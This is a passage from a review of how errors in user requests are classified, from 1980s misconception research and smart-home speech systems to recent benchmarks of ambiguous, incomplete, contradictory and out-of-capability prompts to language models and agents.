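Both groups also have a residual type, for cases where the system can find no reason for the belief. The correction depends on why the user holds the belief. A teacher might tell a pupil who calls a whale a fish that whales do have fins, but are warm-blooded and feed their young on milk. McCoy shared some of Norman and Reason's interest in causes, but looked for them in the structure of the user's knowledge rather than in attention or memory. In *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions*, McCoy (1988)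 reported that a small number of correction strategies could account for many of the responses people gave.

The scheme depends on McCoy's explicit assumption that the system's knowledge is complete and correct. A user's belief counts as "wrong" if it contradicts that knowledge. For example, a cook who calls a tomato a vegetable is using the word in its normal kitchen sense, but a system with a botanist's database would record a misconception.

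Other researchers worked on detecting misconceptions. Webber and Mays (1983), in *Varieties of User Misconceptions*, were among those who proposed ways to recognise questions that go beyond the system's model of its subject and identify the cause. Some of these questions fail only because of what the database currently contains, while others would always fail, such as a question about which students teach a course when the database allows only staff to teach. Calistri (1989), in *Classifying and Detecting Plan-Based Misconceptions*, sorted mistakes in users' plans into fifteen categories, then reduced these to five types that a program could detect.

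### Misunderstanding and non-understanding

Speech adds further points of failure because the system also has to hear the user. The psychologist Herbert Clark described conversation as joint work in which people keep checking that they understand each other well enough for their purpose. He called this process *grounding* and divided it into four levels. Paek's *Toward a Taxonomy of Communication Errors* (2003) used these levels to compare errors that linguists, speech pathologists and computer scientists had described separately. One of Paek's examples is a speaker who says "This room is cold" to mean "Please close the window".

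| Level | What the listener has to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Attend to the speaker | The listener is wearing headphones |
| Signal | Identify the words | The listener hears "This room is old" |
| Intention | Recognise what the speaker means by them | The listener thinks "cold" refers to the decor |
| Conversation | Take up what the speaker proposes | The listener agrees that it's chilly and stays seated |

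A failure at one level prevents success at every level above it, since someone who hasn't heard the words cannot grasp their meaning. Success at the top level, such as the listener getting up and closing the window, is therefore evidence that all four levels worked. Four levels that can each be settled or uncertain would give sixteen combinations if the levels were independent, but this dependence leaves only five. Either all four levels are settled, or the trouble starts at one of them and affects every level above it.

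Two of the five are especially useful for sorting errors in requests. In a *non-understanding*, which Paek places at the signal level, the listener fails to find a complete and unique interpretation. The listener normally knows this and can ask. In a *misunderstanding*, which Paek places at the intention level, the listener has a complete interpretation and believes it is correct, but the speaker meant something else. Only the speaker is in a position to notice, and may decide to let it pass. Paek left such unspoken cases out of the taxonomy, arguing that it is unclear whether an error has occurred if the speaker chooses not to treat it as one.

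These terms classify a request by its outcome rather than its content. For example, "Switch on the lamp on the right" is ambiguous if there are two lamps to the right of a sofa. If the system detects both lamps and asks which one to switch on, that is a non-understanding. If it switches on the wrong lamp, that is a misunderstanding. Thompson counted only failures to find an interpretation, so the figures exclude misunderstandings.

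Paek warned that in spoken dialogue systems, unlike in people, doubt about the words may never carry over into doubt about the meaning, because separate components often recognise the speech and match it to commands. The system can then act with high confidence on words it barely recognised. Paek also wanted to match each type of error to a repair that people already use. In one study, non-native speakers disrupted conversations with native speakers when they put off asking about something and returned to it later, so Paek recommended that systems clear up doubts at once.

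### Errors in a smart home

In 2007, Oulasvirta, Engelbrecht and colleagues made the most direct attempt to adapt general theories of human error to requests in ordinary language, in *Communication Failures in the Speech-Based Control of Smart Home Systems*. They tried several existing error taxonomies on their data and modified them until the categories covered most of what they saw. The data came from INSPIRE, a German-language system that controlled lamps, blinds, a fan, a television and other devices in a laboratory they had furnished as a living room.

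Twenty-four people aged 19 to 29 each worked through three stories containing 9 to 11 tasks. The instructions described situations and avoided suggesting commands, for example by saying that the room felt hot and asking the participant to get some fresh air from the fan. A hidden person replaced the speech recogniser and typed what participants said, which removed recognition errors. Technical problems spoiled one participant's data, and 26% of the remaining 2,343 exchanges between user and system contained at least one error.

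| Level | What goes wrong | Share of exchanges | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system lacks the function | 4.0% | 12% | "Please switch on two lamps" |
| Task | The command is valid, but not at this point | 5.9% | 18% | Choosing a programme by number and adding another command |
| Command | A synonym or different grammar would have worked | 12.8% | 40% | "I would have liked to check my messages" |
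| Concept | The system represents time, place or attributes differently | 7.1% | 22% | Asking it to record "now" |

The remaining errors included silences and typing errors by the hidden operator. A second coder labelled 300 of the exchanges, and agreement was respectable, with kappa above 0.60 for all four levels. Agreement was weaker for the consequences of errors, where kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.58, and for some of the finer divisions, such as errors about time and place.

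The categories do not separate slips from mistakes, because Oulasvirta and colleagues compared users' words only with the assigned task and the shortest route through the dialogue. They counted any departure from that route as an error, including commands a parser would not catch because the system accepted them, even though they led the user away from the goal.

The researchers chose goals that INSPIRE could fulfil, so nobody could ask for something wholly outside its range. Goal-level errors arose only in the steps that people chose along the way, so their 12% share is probably lower than it would be for newcomers pursuing their own aims. Removing the speech recogniser also changed the mix of errors. In an earlier study they cite, of a system for reserving conference rooms, problems with recognising speech and dividing up the audio caused about 65% of the non-understandings.

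The shortest route depends on the system, as two of the definitions show. A command-level error is a request that would have worked with a synonym or different grammar, and a concept-level error is one that would have worked if the system had represented the world differently. These two types account for 62% of the errors. Most people would have understood "record this now", but INSPIRE had no access to the current time. If the designers had added every missing word and construction, the command-level errors would have disappeared, and goal-level errors would have risen from 12% of all errors to about 21% of those remaining, even if users had said exactly the same things. Oulasvirta and colleagues recognised this and stated that they did not use "error" to imply that the user was at fault.

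Making the system more flexible did not always help, because each addition to what it accepted gave people a reason to expect more. INSPIRE could switch on one lamp or all three, and people who knew that "all of the lamps" worked had good reason to expect "two lamps" to work. It understood "today" and "tomorrow" but not "now". The word *Nachrichten* could mean the news on television or the messages on the answering machine, so the designers introduced the unusual word *Fernsehnachrichten* ("TV news"), which users took time to pick up.

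Most of these errors did little more than delay the participants, who completed 99.2% of the tasks. In 49% of cases an error left the user no closer to the goal, usually because the system repeated or rephrased its question or offered help. In 36% the system used part of what the user had said, and in 11% the user had to go back at least one step.

The overall figure of 26% is close to Thompson's 28%, but the resemblance means little because Thompson counted messages that a parser rejected, while Oulasvirta and colleagues counted exchanges that strayed from the best route, including some in which the system accepted the command. The differences within the smart-home study are more informative because they come from the same people in the same sessions. These people made errors in 39% of their utterances about the lamps and the television, but in only 13% of those about the blinds. They had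 to specify which of three lamps they meant, and one of the lamps could not be dimmed.

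## How are faulty requests to language models classified?

Unlike a parser, which rejects malformed input, a language model responds to almost any request, even one that is misspelled, incomplete or self-contradictory, and the response is often what the user wanted. Researchers therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as a fault in a prompt, and they have published several schemes for this since 2024. Most come with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test requests for comparing models, and cover only the kind of request in that benchmark.

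### Ambiguous questions

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, divided ambiguous questions into eight classes in three groups.

| Group | Class | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Unfamiliar | The model does not know the thing named | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast" |
| Epistemic misalignment | Contradiction | The question and its examples do not fit a single reading | A labelling task with an unnamed category |
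| Linguistic ambiguity | Lexical | A term has several meanings | "Tell me about the source of Nile" (a river or a board game) |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Semantic | Missing context allows several readings | "When did he land on the moon?" |
| Aleatoric output | Whom | A personal detail is missing | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" |
| Aleatoric output | When | A time is missing | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" |
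| Aleatoric output | Where | A place is missing | "Tell me how to reach New York" |
| Aleatoric output | What | Some other detail is missing | "Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy?" (a film, a TV series or a game) |

"Epistemic misalignment" means the question does not fit the model's knowledge. "Aleatoric output" means the question is well formed but the right answer depends on a detail the user did not give. In the terms used for Ana's dinner request, requests in the four "aleatoric" classes are underspecified and those in the two "linguistic" classes are ambiguous.

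The "contradiction" class has a misleading name. In the example, the user tells the model to output X if a sentence contains a certain category and Y otherwise, but does not name the category. "The critic is in the restaurant" is labeled X and "The butterfly is in the river" is labeled Y. The model then has to label "The boar is in the theatre". The answer is Y if the category is people and X if it is indoor places. The request is ambiguous rather than contradictory, because both categories fit the two labeled sentences.

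Whether a request is "unfamiliar" depends on the model as much as on the user, as with the 1980 category of relatively ill-formed requests. A product that went on sale after a model was trained would be unfamiliar to it even if the user made no mistake. Zhang and colleagues used invented names that no model could know in their test questions.

The three groups draw on a 1989 framework that separates inputs, processes and outputs to study how technology supports group work. The classes also reflect the available data, because Zhang and colleagues assembled about 12,000 questions largely from seven existing datasets. For example, "semantic" ambiguity covers only unclear pronouns in practice, because the dataset they used for it deals with those. Each question has one class, but it can fit more than one definition. "How many goals did he score in the World Cup?", for instance, lacks both a name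 and a year.

Models of the time did badly on this benchmark, though that result is now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, correctly judged whether a question was ambiguous about 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Questions with errors in them

Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mis-prompt*, covered a wider range of faults, with four main categories and 14 subcategories:

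- *Language errors* are mistakes in spelling, grammar or punctuation, as in "Whear can I find the histori of the renowns Renaissance art?"
- *Incomplete information* means a missing person, place, time or subject, as in "Why did the system fail to increase output?"
- *Factual errors* involve a wrong entity, relation or circumstance. One question asks how Thomas Edison won the Nobel Prize for Literature, and another which Shakespeare play ends with Frodo Baggins destroying the One Ring.
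- *Logical errors* are fallacies of relevance, presumption, weak induction or ambiguity. One question takes it for granted that all dogs can fly and asks how to build kennels for them.

These categories come from research, mostly on text other than prompts. The types of factual error come from a study of machine-written summaries, the types of logical error from work on fallacies in arguments, and the types of missing information from work on detecting misinformation. GPT-4o produced roughly 1,000 prompts for each subcategory, partly by rewriting material from existing datasets. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can write prompts to fit these categories, but it is not evidence that users make such errors.

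Zeng and colleagues give each prompt one category, although some prompts fit two. They class the flying dogs prompt as a fallacy of presumption, but its claim that "all dogs can fly" is also a factual error. Some of the prompts they class as incomplete are an odd fit for that category. One tells a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium and then asks which city the aquarium is in, which nobody could work out from the story. Zeng and colleagues treat the missing location as a user error, but the user hasn't left out anything they know, so the prompt is closer to an out-of-capability request.

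The benchmark tests whether models point out errors without being told to look for them. Zeng and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty prompts that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o's F1 for detection was 73% on factual errors, about 41% on both logical errors and incomplete information, and only 6.5% on language errors. The last score is less bad than it looks, because a response counts as a detection only if it explicitly says that the prompt contains an error. A model that reads "whear" as "where" and answers the question fails by this measure, even though most users would be happy with the answer.

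### Requests to agents

If an agent misreads a request, it may change a booking or spend money. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) therefore grouped users' faulty requests by what the agent should do about them. In their method, ReIn (short for "Reasoning Inception"), a second model checks the conversation for known types of error and inserts a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning. Their examples include these requests to an airline's agent:

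| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Anaphora | Adding three bags to "that trip" without saying which trip |
| Ambiguous | Multiple interpretation | Asking to "upgrade" a reservation without saying how |
| Ambiguous | Contradiction | Keeping business class while changing to the cheapest economy option |
| Unsupported | Action | Choosing an aisle seat when the agent has no tool for choosing seats |
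| Unsupported | Parameter | Changing a flight, which the agent can do, but with priority boarding, which it cannot add |
| Unsupported | Domain | Asking an airline's agent for a weather forecast |

For an ambiguous request, the agent should file an internal error report and then fulfil the user's goal. For an unsupported request, it should explain its limits and transfer the user to a human.

Kim and colleagues took the ambiguous types from earlier research on dialogue and chose the two groups and their recovery plans themselves. They built the faulty conversations by adapting an existing benchmark, so the scheme does not come from user logs. The types within a group overlap. For instance, their examples include extra legroom as both an unsupported action and an unsupported parameter. The overlap is harmless because the agent would transfer the user either way.

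Overlap between the groups is more serious, because Kim and colleagues count choosing the wrong recovery plan as a failure. In one example, a user asks for the "fastest" flight. The checking model labelled this an unsupported parameter, because the agent could not pick the fastest flight automatically, and recommended transferring the user to a human. But according to its output, a human could also better work out whether "fastest" meant the shortest flight or the earliest arrival. The request was therefore also ambiguous, and the agent could have resolved the ambiguity with one question.

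Some evidence suggests that grouping by remedy works. Kim and colleagues left contradictions and unsupported domains out of the checking model's instructions, and ReIn still improved results on both. Without ReIn, agents completed almost none of the ambiguous tasks, but the size of the improvement is harder to interpret because success required filing the internal report, a step that Kim and colleagues had added.

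RUT-Bench, a benchmark from Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, classifies the user's behaviour. One of its seven categories is the ideal user, and the other six are:

- *Underspecification*: the user leaves out essential details.
- *Information overload*: the user buries the request in irrelevant material.
- *Fabricated parameters*: the user refers to an option or capability that does not exist.
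- *Goal switching*: the user interrupts the task with side goals.
- *Contradictory constraints*: the user sets conditions that conflict.
- *Impatience and hostility*: the user is rude or applies pressure.

Yang, Xu and colleagues adapted this scheme from the philosophers Paul Grice, J. L. Austin and John Searle's theories of how people use language. Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to say enough but not too much, to be truthful and relevant, and to be clear. Underspecification looks like a failure to say enough, information overload like saying too much, and fabricated parameters like a failure to be truthful.

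To compare the categories with real use, they then had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. It found faulty behaviour in 22.6% of them, most often underspecification. This shows that at least some of the six behaviours occur, but it could not have shown that a category was missing, because the labelling prompt had no "other" option and a conversation with a different kind of fault would have counted as ideal. They also told GPT-5.4 to assign no label if the evidence was weak, so 22.6% is a cautious figure. The categories can overlap, since the prompt allowed up to two labels per conversation, although each faulty conversation in the benchmark has only one.

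Not all six behaviours are instruction errors, since a rude request can be complete, correct and clear. Tone still seems to have a small effect. Yang, Xu and colleagues wrote each of 234 tasks in seven versions, one per category. On average, the five leading proprietary models completed 42.9% of the ideal versions, 38.1% of the hostile versions and 23.5% of the underspecified versions. As in *AM-Bench*, some of the drop for underspecified versions may come from agents that sensibly stopped to ask for clarification.

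### Instructions that conflict

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *ConInstruct*, a benchmark solely for contradictory requests. They began with 100 writing and question-answering tasks, such as drafting an email, and had GPT-4o add six types of constraint to each: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that conflicted with the existing ones, and human annotators corrected the results.

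The benchmark has nine types of conflict. Six are between two constraints of the same type. For example, an email cannot have five paragraphs of at least 80 words each and also stay within 300 words. The other three are between a phrase constraint and one about keywords, content or style. A text that has to open with "Embark on an unforgettable journey" cannot also avoid the word "unforgettable".

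The six constraint types come from earlier research on how well models follow instructions. He et al. chose the conflicts partly because a program or a model could check them easily. Six constraint types can form 15 mixed pairs, so the three mixed conflicts leave 12 uncovered. The nine conflict types don't overlap as long as each constraint clearly belongs to one type, but some constraints don't. For example, a request to include a Chinese idiom counts as a format constraint, although it could equally count as a content constraint.

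The annotators also rewrote any conflict that was open to dispute. If an email "should contain 150–200 words" and "must be brief", whether the requirements conflict depends on what the user considers brief. Rewriting these conflicts makes the labels more reliable, but it removes a kind of conflict that people probably write often.

When He and colleagues asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict, the stronger ones did well:

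| Model | F1, same type | F1, mixed types | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 74.6% | 86.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.7% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

Half of the instructions in most of these tests contained a conflict, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%. Mixed conflicts were harder than same-type conflicts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap was small for the two newer models. The distinction between the two kinds of conflict may therefore reflect the limits of 2024 models more than the instructions themselves.

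The same models flagged conflicts much less often when they only had to carry out the instruction. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o carried it out without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it told the user in only 45% of cases. When the models were told to check for conflicts first, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of cases with one conflict, but also in 40% of cases with none.

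In a more recent study with similar results, *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller, without saying which took priority. The models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers when asked whether the roles were compatible, but left it out of half their answers when given an ordinary task. Some of the pairs, such as "helpful" and "cautious", are more tensions than contradictions, since one answer could be both. It is less worrying if a model handles those without comment.

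A request can also conflict with something outside it. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, contains 32 tasks in which two of three sources disagree: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the project's documentation. In these tasks, the user's request may not be faulty in itself. *KC-Bench* (2026) separates two further situations. If a user's premise contradicts a known fact, the agent should reject it. If the user gives an email address that matches the shop's records and a name that doesn't, the agent should ask before doing anything sensitive. In both situations the request doesn't match the world, so both would count as incorrect requests here, but they need different responses.

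### Prompts built into software

Developers also write prompts that a program sends to a model many times, often with each user's text inserted. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in such prompts into six dimensions with 27 subtypes.

| Dimension | Example of a defect |
|---|---|
| Specification and intent | "Make it better", with no criteria |
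| Input and content | The text asks for a web form with three fields, but the attached sketch shows five |
| Structure and formatting | A block of code that opens but never closes |
| Context and memory | "This fix didn't solve the issue", after the model has suggested several fixes |
| Performance and efficiency | Twenty full code files in a single prompt |
| Maintainability and engineering | A developer corrects one copy of a prompt and misses another |

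Tian and colleagues derived the scheme from a review of research papers and of guidelines from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then refined it in workshops. They aimed for categories that do not overlap, but some do. "Underspecified constraints" and "undefined output format" are subtypes in different dimensions, yet for the first they advise, among other things, defining the output format. "This fix didn't solve the issue" would also fit under ambiguous instructions.

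Much of the scheme falls outside the definition of an instruction error. A prompt that exists in several copies may be hard to maintain, but each copy can still be a good instruction. Other subtypes describe failures of the model, such as no longer following an instruction from early in a long conversation. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt and the model are separate sources of failure. They propose calling something a defect only relative to a particular model, its settings and the developer's standards, much as Carbonell and Hayes defined ungrammatical input in 1983. They also expect the importance of each type to change as models improve.

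### How the schemes line up

The table below matches the categories to the five basic types of instruction error. Some of the matches are approximate.

| Scheme | Underspecified | Ambiguous | Incorrect | Contradictory | Out-of-capability | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAMBER | Whom, when, where, what | Lexical, semantic, "contradiction" | Unfamiliar (in part) | – | – | Unfamiliar, if the thing exists |
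| Mis-prompt | Incomplete information | Fallacy of ambiguity | Factual errors, fallacy of presumption | – | – | Language errors, other fallacies |
| ReIn | – | Anaphora, multiple interpretation | – | Contradiction | Action, parameter, domain | – |
| RUT-Bench | Underspecification | – | Fabricated parameters (in part) | Contradictory constraints | Fabricated parameters (in part) | Information overload, goal switching, hostility |
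| ConInstruct | – | – | – | All nine types | – | – |
| Prompt defects | Underspecified constraints, undefined output format, missing context | Ambiguous instruction, unclear reference | Incorrect information, intent misalignment | Conflicting instructions, text and image that disagree | – | Most other subtypes |

None of the schemes has a separate category for each of the five types. Only the two schemes for agents that use tools include out-of-capability requests. This makes sense because an agent with a fixed list of tools has clear limits on what it can do, whereas a chatbot can try to answer almost anything.

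The schemes differ most in how they classify contradictions. RUT-Bench has a separate category for them, the prompt-defect scheme includes them as a subtype, Kim and colleagues count them as ambiguous, and Mis-prompt has no category for them.

One of CLAMBER's examples shows how far the schemes can disagree. Suppose a shopper types "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast" to an online shop's assistant. Google makes the Chromecast, a device for streaming video to a television. The shopper may wrongly believe that Samsung makes it, may have meant to type "Chromebook" (a type of laptop that Samsung makes), or may want a Chromecast for a Samsung television.

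The request is ambiguous by Zhang and colleagues' definitions because it names something unfamiliar, so the assistant should ask what the shopper means. It also fits Zeng and colleagues' definition of a factual error about an entity, in which case the assistant should say that the question contains a mistake, correct it and suggest a better wording. It could be an unsupported parameter under Kim and colleagues' scheme, since the assistant can look up prices but not for a product that doesn't exist, and the shopper would then be passed to a human. The same scheme could also class it as having multiple interpretations, in which case the assistant would file an error report and continue.

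A sensible shop assistant would probably say that Google makes the Chromecast and ask whether the shopper wants that or a Samsung Chromebook. This reply both corrects and asks, so it works whichever mistake the shopper made. The three schemes label the request differently because one compares it with the model's knowledge, one with the facts and one with the list of available tools. None compares it with what the shopper wanted, which can't be determined from its six words.

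## Do the classic categories fit prompt writing?

If the clerk who lost her report in 1988 had mistyped her command as `dle *.txt`, the computer would have returned an error message and deleted nothing. A language model with access to her files would probably interpret "dle" as "delete" and delete them. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people asking an AI assistant for help with software, quotes a participant who found it easy to choose words because the model "was accepting anything I typed".

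Silent errors existed before language models. For example, the command `del *.txt` ran even if the user had meant something else. But when an older system did reject a request, the user knew that something was wrong. Without such rejections, users find errors mainly by comparing the request, or its result, with what they wanted.

That comparison can be hard even for the user. Subramonyam and colleagues used the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that anticipates what a model will do with them, and divided it into three gaps. In the capability gap, the user can't spell out how the task should be done. In the instruction gap, the user can't find words that the model will interpret as intended. In the intentionality gap, the user states only a goal, skips the planning, and so has nothing to compare the output with. Someone who asks for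 a one-page summary without deciding which details matter will find it hard to tell whether the summary dropped an important one. The argument is theoretical and dates from 2023, but the last gap is still a problem for anyone who wants to count errors, because an outside annotator can hardly tell whether a request was wrong if even the user doesn't know whether the result is right.

### Typing slips

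A garbled word in a traditional command made it fail, while one in a prompt makes a good answer somewhat less likely. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors using the keyboard layouts of several languages. Models consistently did worse with the errors, particularly on tasks that involved reasoning or writing text, and large models were not reliably more robust than small ones.

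Real prompts often contain more than one kind of flaw. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on questions from six benchmarks with typing errors and second-language-style grammar added, separately and together. The combination generally lowered scores more than either change alone. On closed-ended questions, the combined loss was usually close to or smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. A program produced all the errors, and Liu and colleagues warn that these errors do not represent everyday typing. At the most severe setting, some prompts may have lost information that any reader would need.

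Slips can also change the task, which they rarely did with commands. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) put errors into translation instructions for six models and found that misspellings did the most damage. Often the model did not translate at all, or it translated and then did something extra, such as correcting the errors or explaining the translation word by word. Clumsy phrasing mattered less and occasionally helped. The choice of error-free prompt mattered more than most of the realistic errors.

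The more troublesome slips produce a correctly spelled word that the user did not mean, like Ana's "five" for "four". Typing in Japanese creates many chances for this, because people usually type the sound of a word and software converts it into characters, sometimes the wrong ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most research on typing errors has focused on English and paid little attention to such input errors. The category of slip fits both garbled words and unintended ones, but only the garbled words are visibly wrong in the text.

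### Word choice

Furnas and colleagues wanted systems to accept a very large number of synonyms, and language models do, but people still blame their vocabulary when a prompt fails. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning programmers, who struggled to write and edit prompts even for problems at their own level. Many of them thought wording was a key barrier.

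*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they were right, using 1,749 prompts written in early 2023 by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. Each student saw the name and inputs of a small program, along with three to five examples of correct results, and described in words what the program should do. A model then wrote the code, the platform ran the tests, and the student could try again.

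To test the effect of wording alone, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced students' terms for 12 programming concepts with other terms that students use, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. The effects were mostly small across 65 substitutions and two newer models. Replacing a non-standard term with the standard one did not reliably improve results, so the poor vocabulary of failing prompts was mostly a sign of other weaknesses.

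A few substitutions did lower the success rate, such as asking the program to "print" or "display" a result instead of "return" it, or calling a list a "set". These words mean different things in programming. A student who writes "set" for "list" has given an incorrect instruction, unlike the user of Thompson's system who typed "hatch", which was the right word but missing from the system's vocabulary. Much of the old vocabulary category therefore disappears with language models, and what remains belongs under incorrect or ambiguous requests.

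Some prompts contained all the necessary information but failed because they were ambiguous. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a collection that also held other objects. The collection was named `planets`, and the model took "if the key is a planet" to mean "if the key is in `planets`", which was true of everything in it.

### Missing information

Lucchetti and colleagues also looked at what the prompts left out. For each of 33 tasks, experienced teachers listed the pieces of information, or "clues", that described what the program should do. One clue in a task about a grocery bill was that the total should have two decimal places. One student left it out, saw the tests fail, added it and passed. Students' last prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

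The difference is large but somewhat exaggerated, because the teachers based the lists partly on what successful prompts contained. The 40% also includes prompts that passed for odd reasons, such as those in which students had written the expected answers. Still, missing content explains the failures much better than wording does.

The students often tried to repair the wrong thing. Some got stuck in a cycle, in which an edited prompt led back to a failure they had already seen. They eventually solved the problem in 30% of cases with a cycle and 72% of cases without one. Three quarters of the edits within cycles only reworded existing content or changed its level of detail. Thompson's users, with their "mistrust of syntax", had behaved similarly.

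Rewording sometimes helped, however. Of the edits that led straight to a passing program, 43% added no new clue, though about two thirds of those added detail to an existing one. Some of the rest may have succeeded by chance, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different attempts, as *How to Ask the AI* (2026) observes.

The students had tests that showed something was missing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang and colleagues examined what happens without such a signal. The tasks were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, they collected 20 requirements that at least one of three annotators considered important, drawing on published prompts, a model's suggestions about what could go wrong, and an analysis of errors in models' answers. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements and checked the answers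 against all 20, using short programs or a model as the judge. The model judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%. But models still met unstated requirements with near-perfect reliability in 41.1% of cases. At least one combination of model and prompt reached that reliability for 65% of the requirements. The reasoning model, o3-mini, reached it somewhat more often than the other two models.

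Developers seem to be poor at predicting which requirements they need to state. They apparently write down many things that the model would do anyway, since models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts without being told. They also seem to forget special cases. Conditional requirements, which models often missed, made up 40% of the full list but only 14.3% of those from published prompts.

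How a model fills in what a prompt leaves out can also change when the model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements when the prompt left them out, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A prompt can therefore become faulty without anyone editing it. Updates also break old command scripts, but a script that calls a missing command usually stops with an error.

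Stating everything in a prompt can make models less likely to meet each requirement, even though it seems safest. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

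Yang and colleagues searched automatically for the subset of requirements worth stating. The resulting prompts were 41 to 45% shorter and did 3.8% better on average, counting the requirements they left out. An omission is therefore not always an error, and can improve the prompt if the model would do the right thing anyway.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these experiments. The requirements were plausible wishes that annotators had approved, not the needs of actual users planning trips. The results show how well models guess what people commonly want, but provide little evidence of how well they guess needs like Ana's, which few other diners share.

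### False presuppositions

Kaplan's user, who asked about students who had failed a course that had not run, at least received an empty list. A language model asked to write a letter to those students can produce a good one, with nothing in it to show that they don't exist. Tian and colleagues give the example of a prompt stating that a function always returns a positive integer. If this is false, the model may give an answer that follows logically from the premise but is wrong.

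The category carries over without much change, but the system can catch different false beliefs. Kaplan's program could test a belief only against its database, whereas a model can also correct many errors about public facts, such as the one in the question about Edison's Nobel Prize for Literature. It cannot check private facts, such as what the function returns or whether Bella Roma has a roof terrace, unless it has access to the code or the restaurant's details.

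### Beliefs about what the system can do

In the smart-home study, participants learned what INSPIRE could do partly from failed commands. A chat window gives fewer such clues, and a model may write a plausible reply even when it can't do what was asked. The limits also change with each new model or tool, so a user's correct belief about them can soon be out of date. Users can also underestimate a system and never make a request it could handle, which leaves nothing to classify.

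Users bring expectations from search engines and from dealing with people. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, one participant thought the model worked "same as a search engine". Another typed keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Only two of the 16 participants broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted. In Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues' *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), people without AI expertise tried to improve a chatbot by editing its prompts. They worked by trial and error, generalised too much from single results, and expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would. Both studies used models that are now old, and users have had several years to adjust.

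Either of these beliefs can lead to an underspecified request rather than an out-of-capability one. Someone who thinks of the model as a search engine may type only a few keywords, and someone who thinks of it as a colleague may assume it knows things that nobody has told it. "Wrong belief about the system" describes a cause, like Reason's knowledge-based mistakes, while "out-of-capability" describes the content of a request. Both categories are still useful for prompts as long as they are kept separate.

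### Contradictions

Office programs prevented many contradictions by design. For example, choosing one setting could switch off another that conflicted with it. A prompt has no such protection. Tian and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a summary of some code "with extensive detail". They describe the result as unpredictable because the model may follow one instruction or produce a muddled compromise. Models usually carry out conflicting instructions without comment, as He and colleagues found, so the user may not learn that a choice was made.

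The boundaries of the category are also less clear than with commands. Yang and colleagues' requirements for explaining code include a 500-word limit, a step-by-step account of what the code does, and descriptions of its dependencies, side effects, error handling and possible uses. No two of these contradict each other, and an explanation of a ten-line program could satisfy them all, but the programs in the experiment had more than 90 lines. Whether the requirements are contradictory therefore depends on the code that someone later inserts into the prompt.

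### Too many requirements

A request can be complete, clear, correct and consistent but still ask for more at once than a model can reliably deliver. The older schemes have no obvious place for this error. A database that can apply one condition can usually apply 20 just as accurately.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several attempts to measure the effect. In one, IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included only 68%. Some models declined steadily as the number grew, while the strongest were nearly perfect up to a point and then got worse quickly. Most errors at high numbers were omissions. In Reason's terms these look like lapses, but the computer makes them rather than the user.

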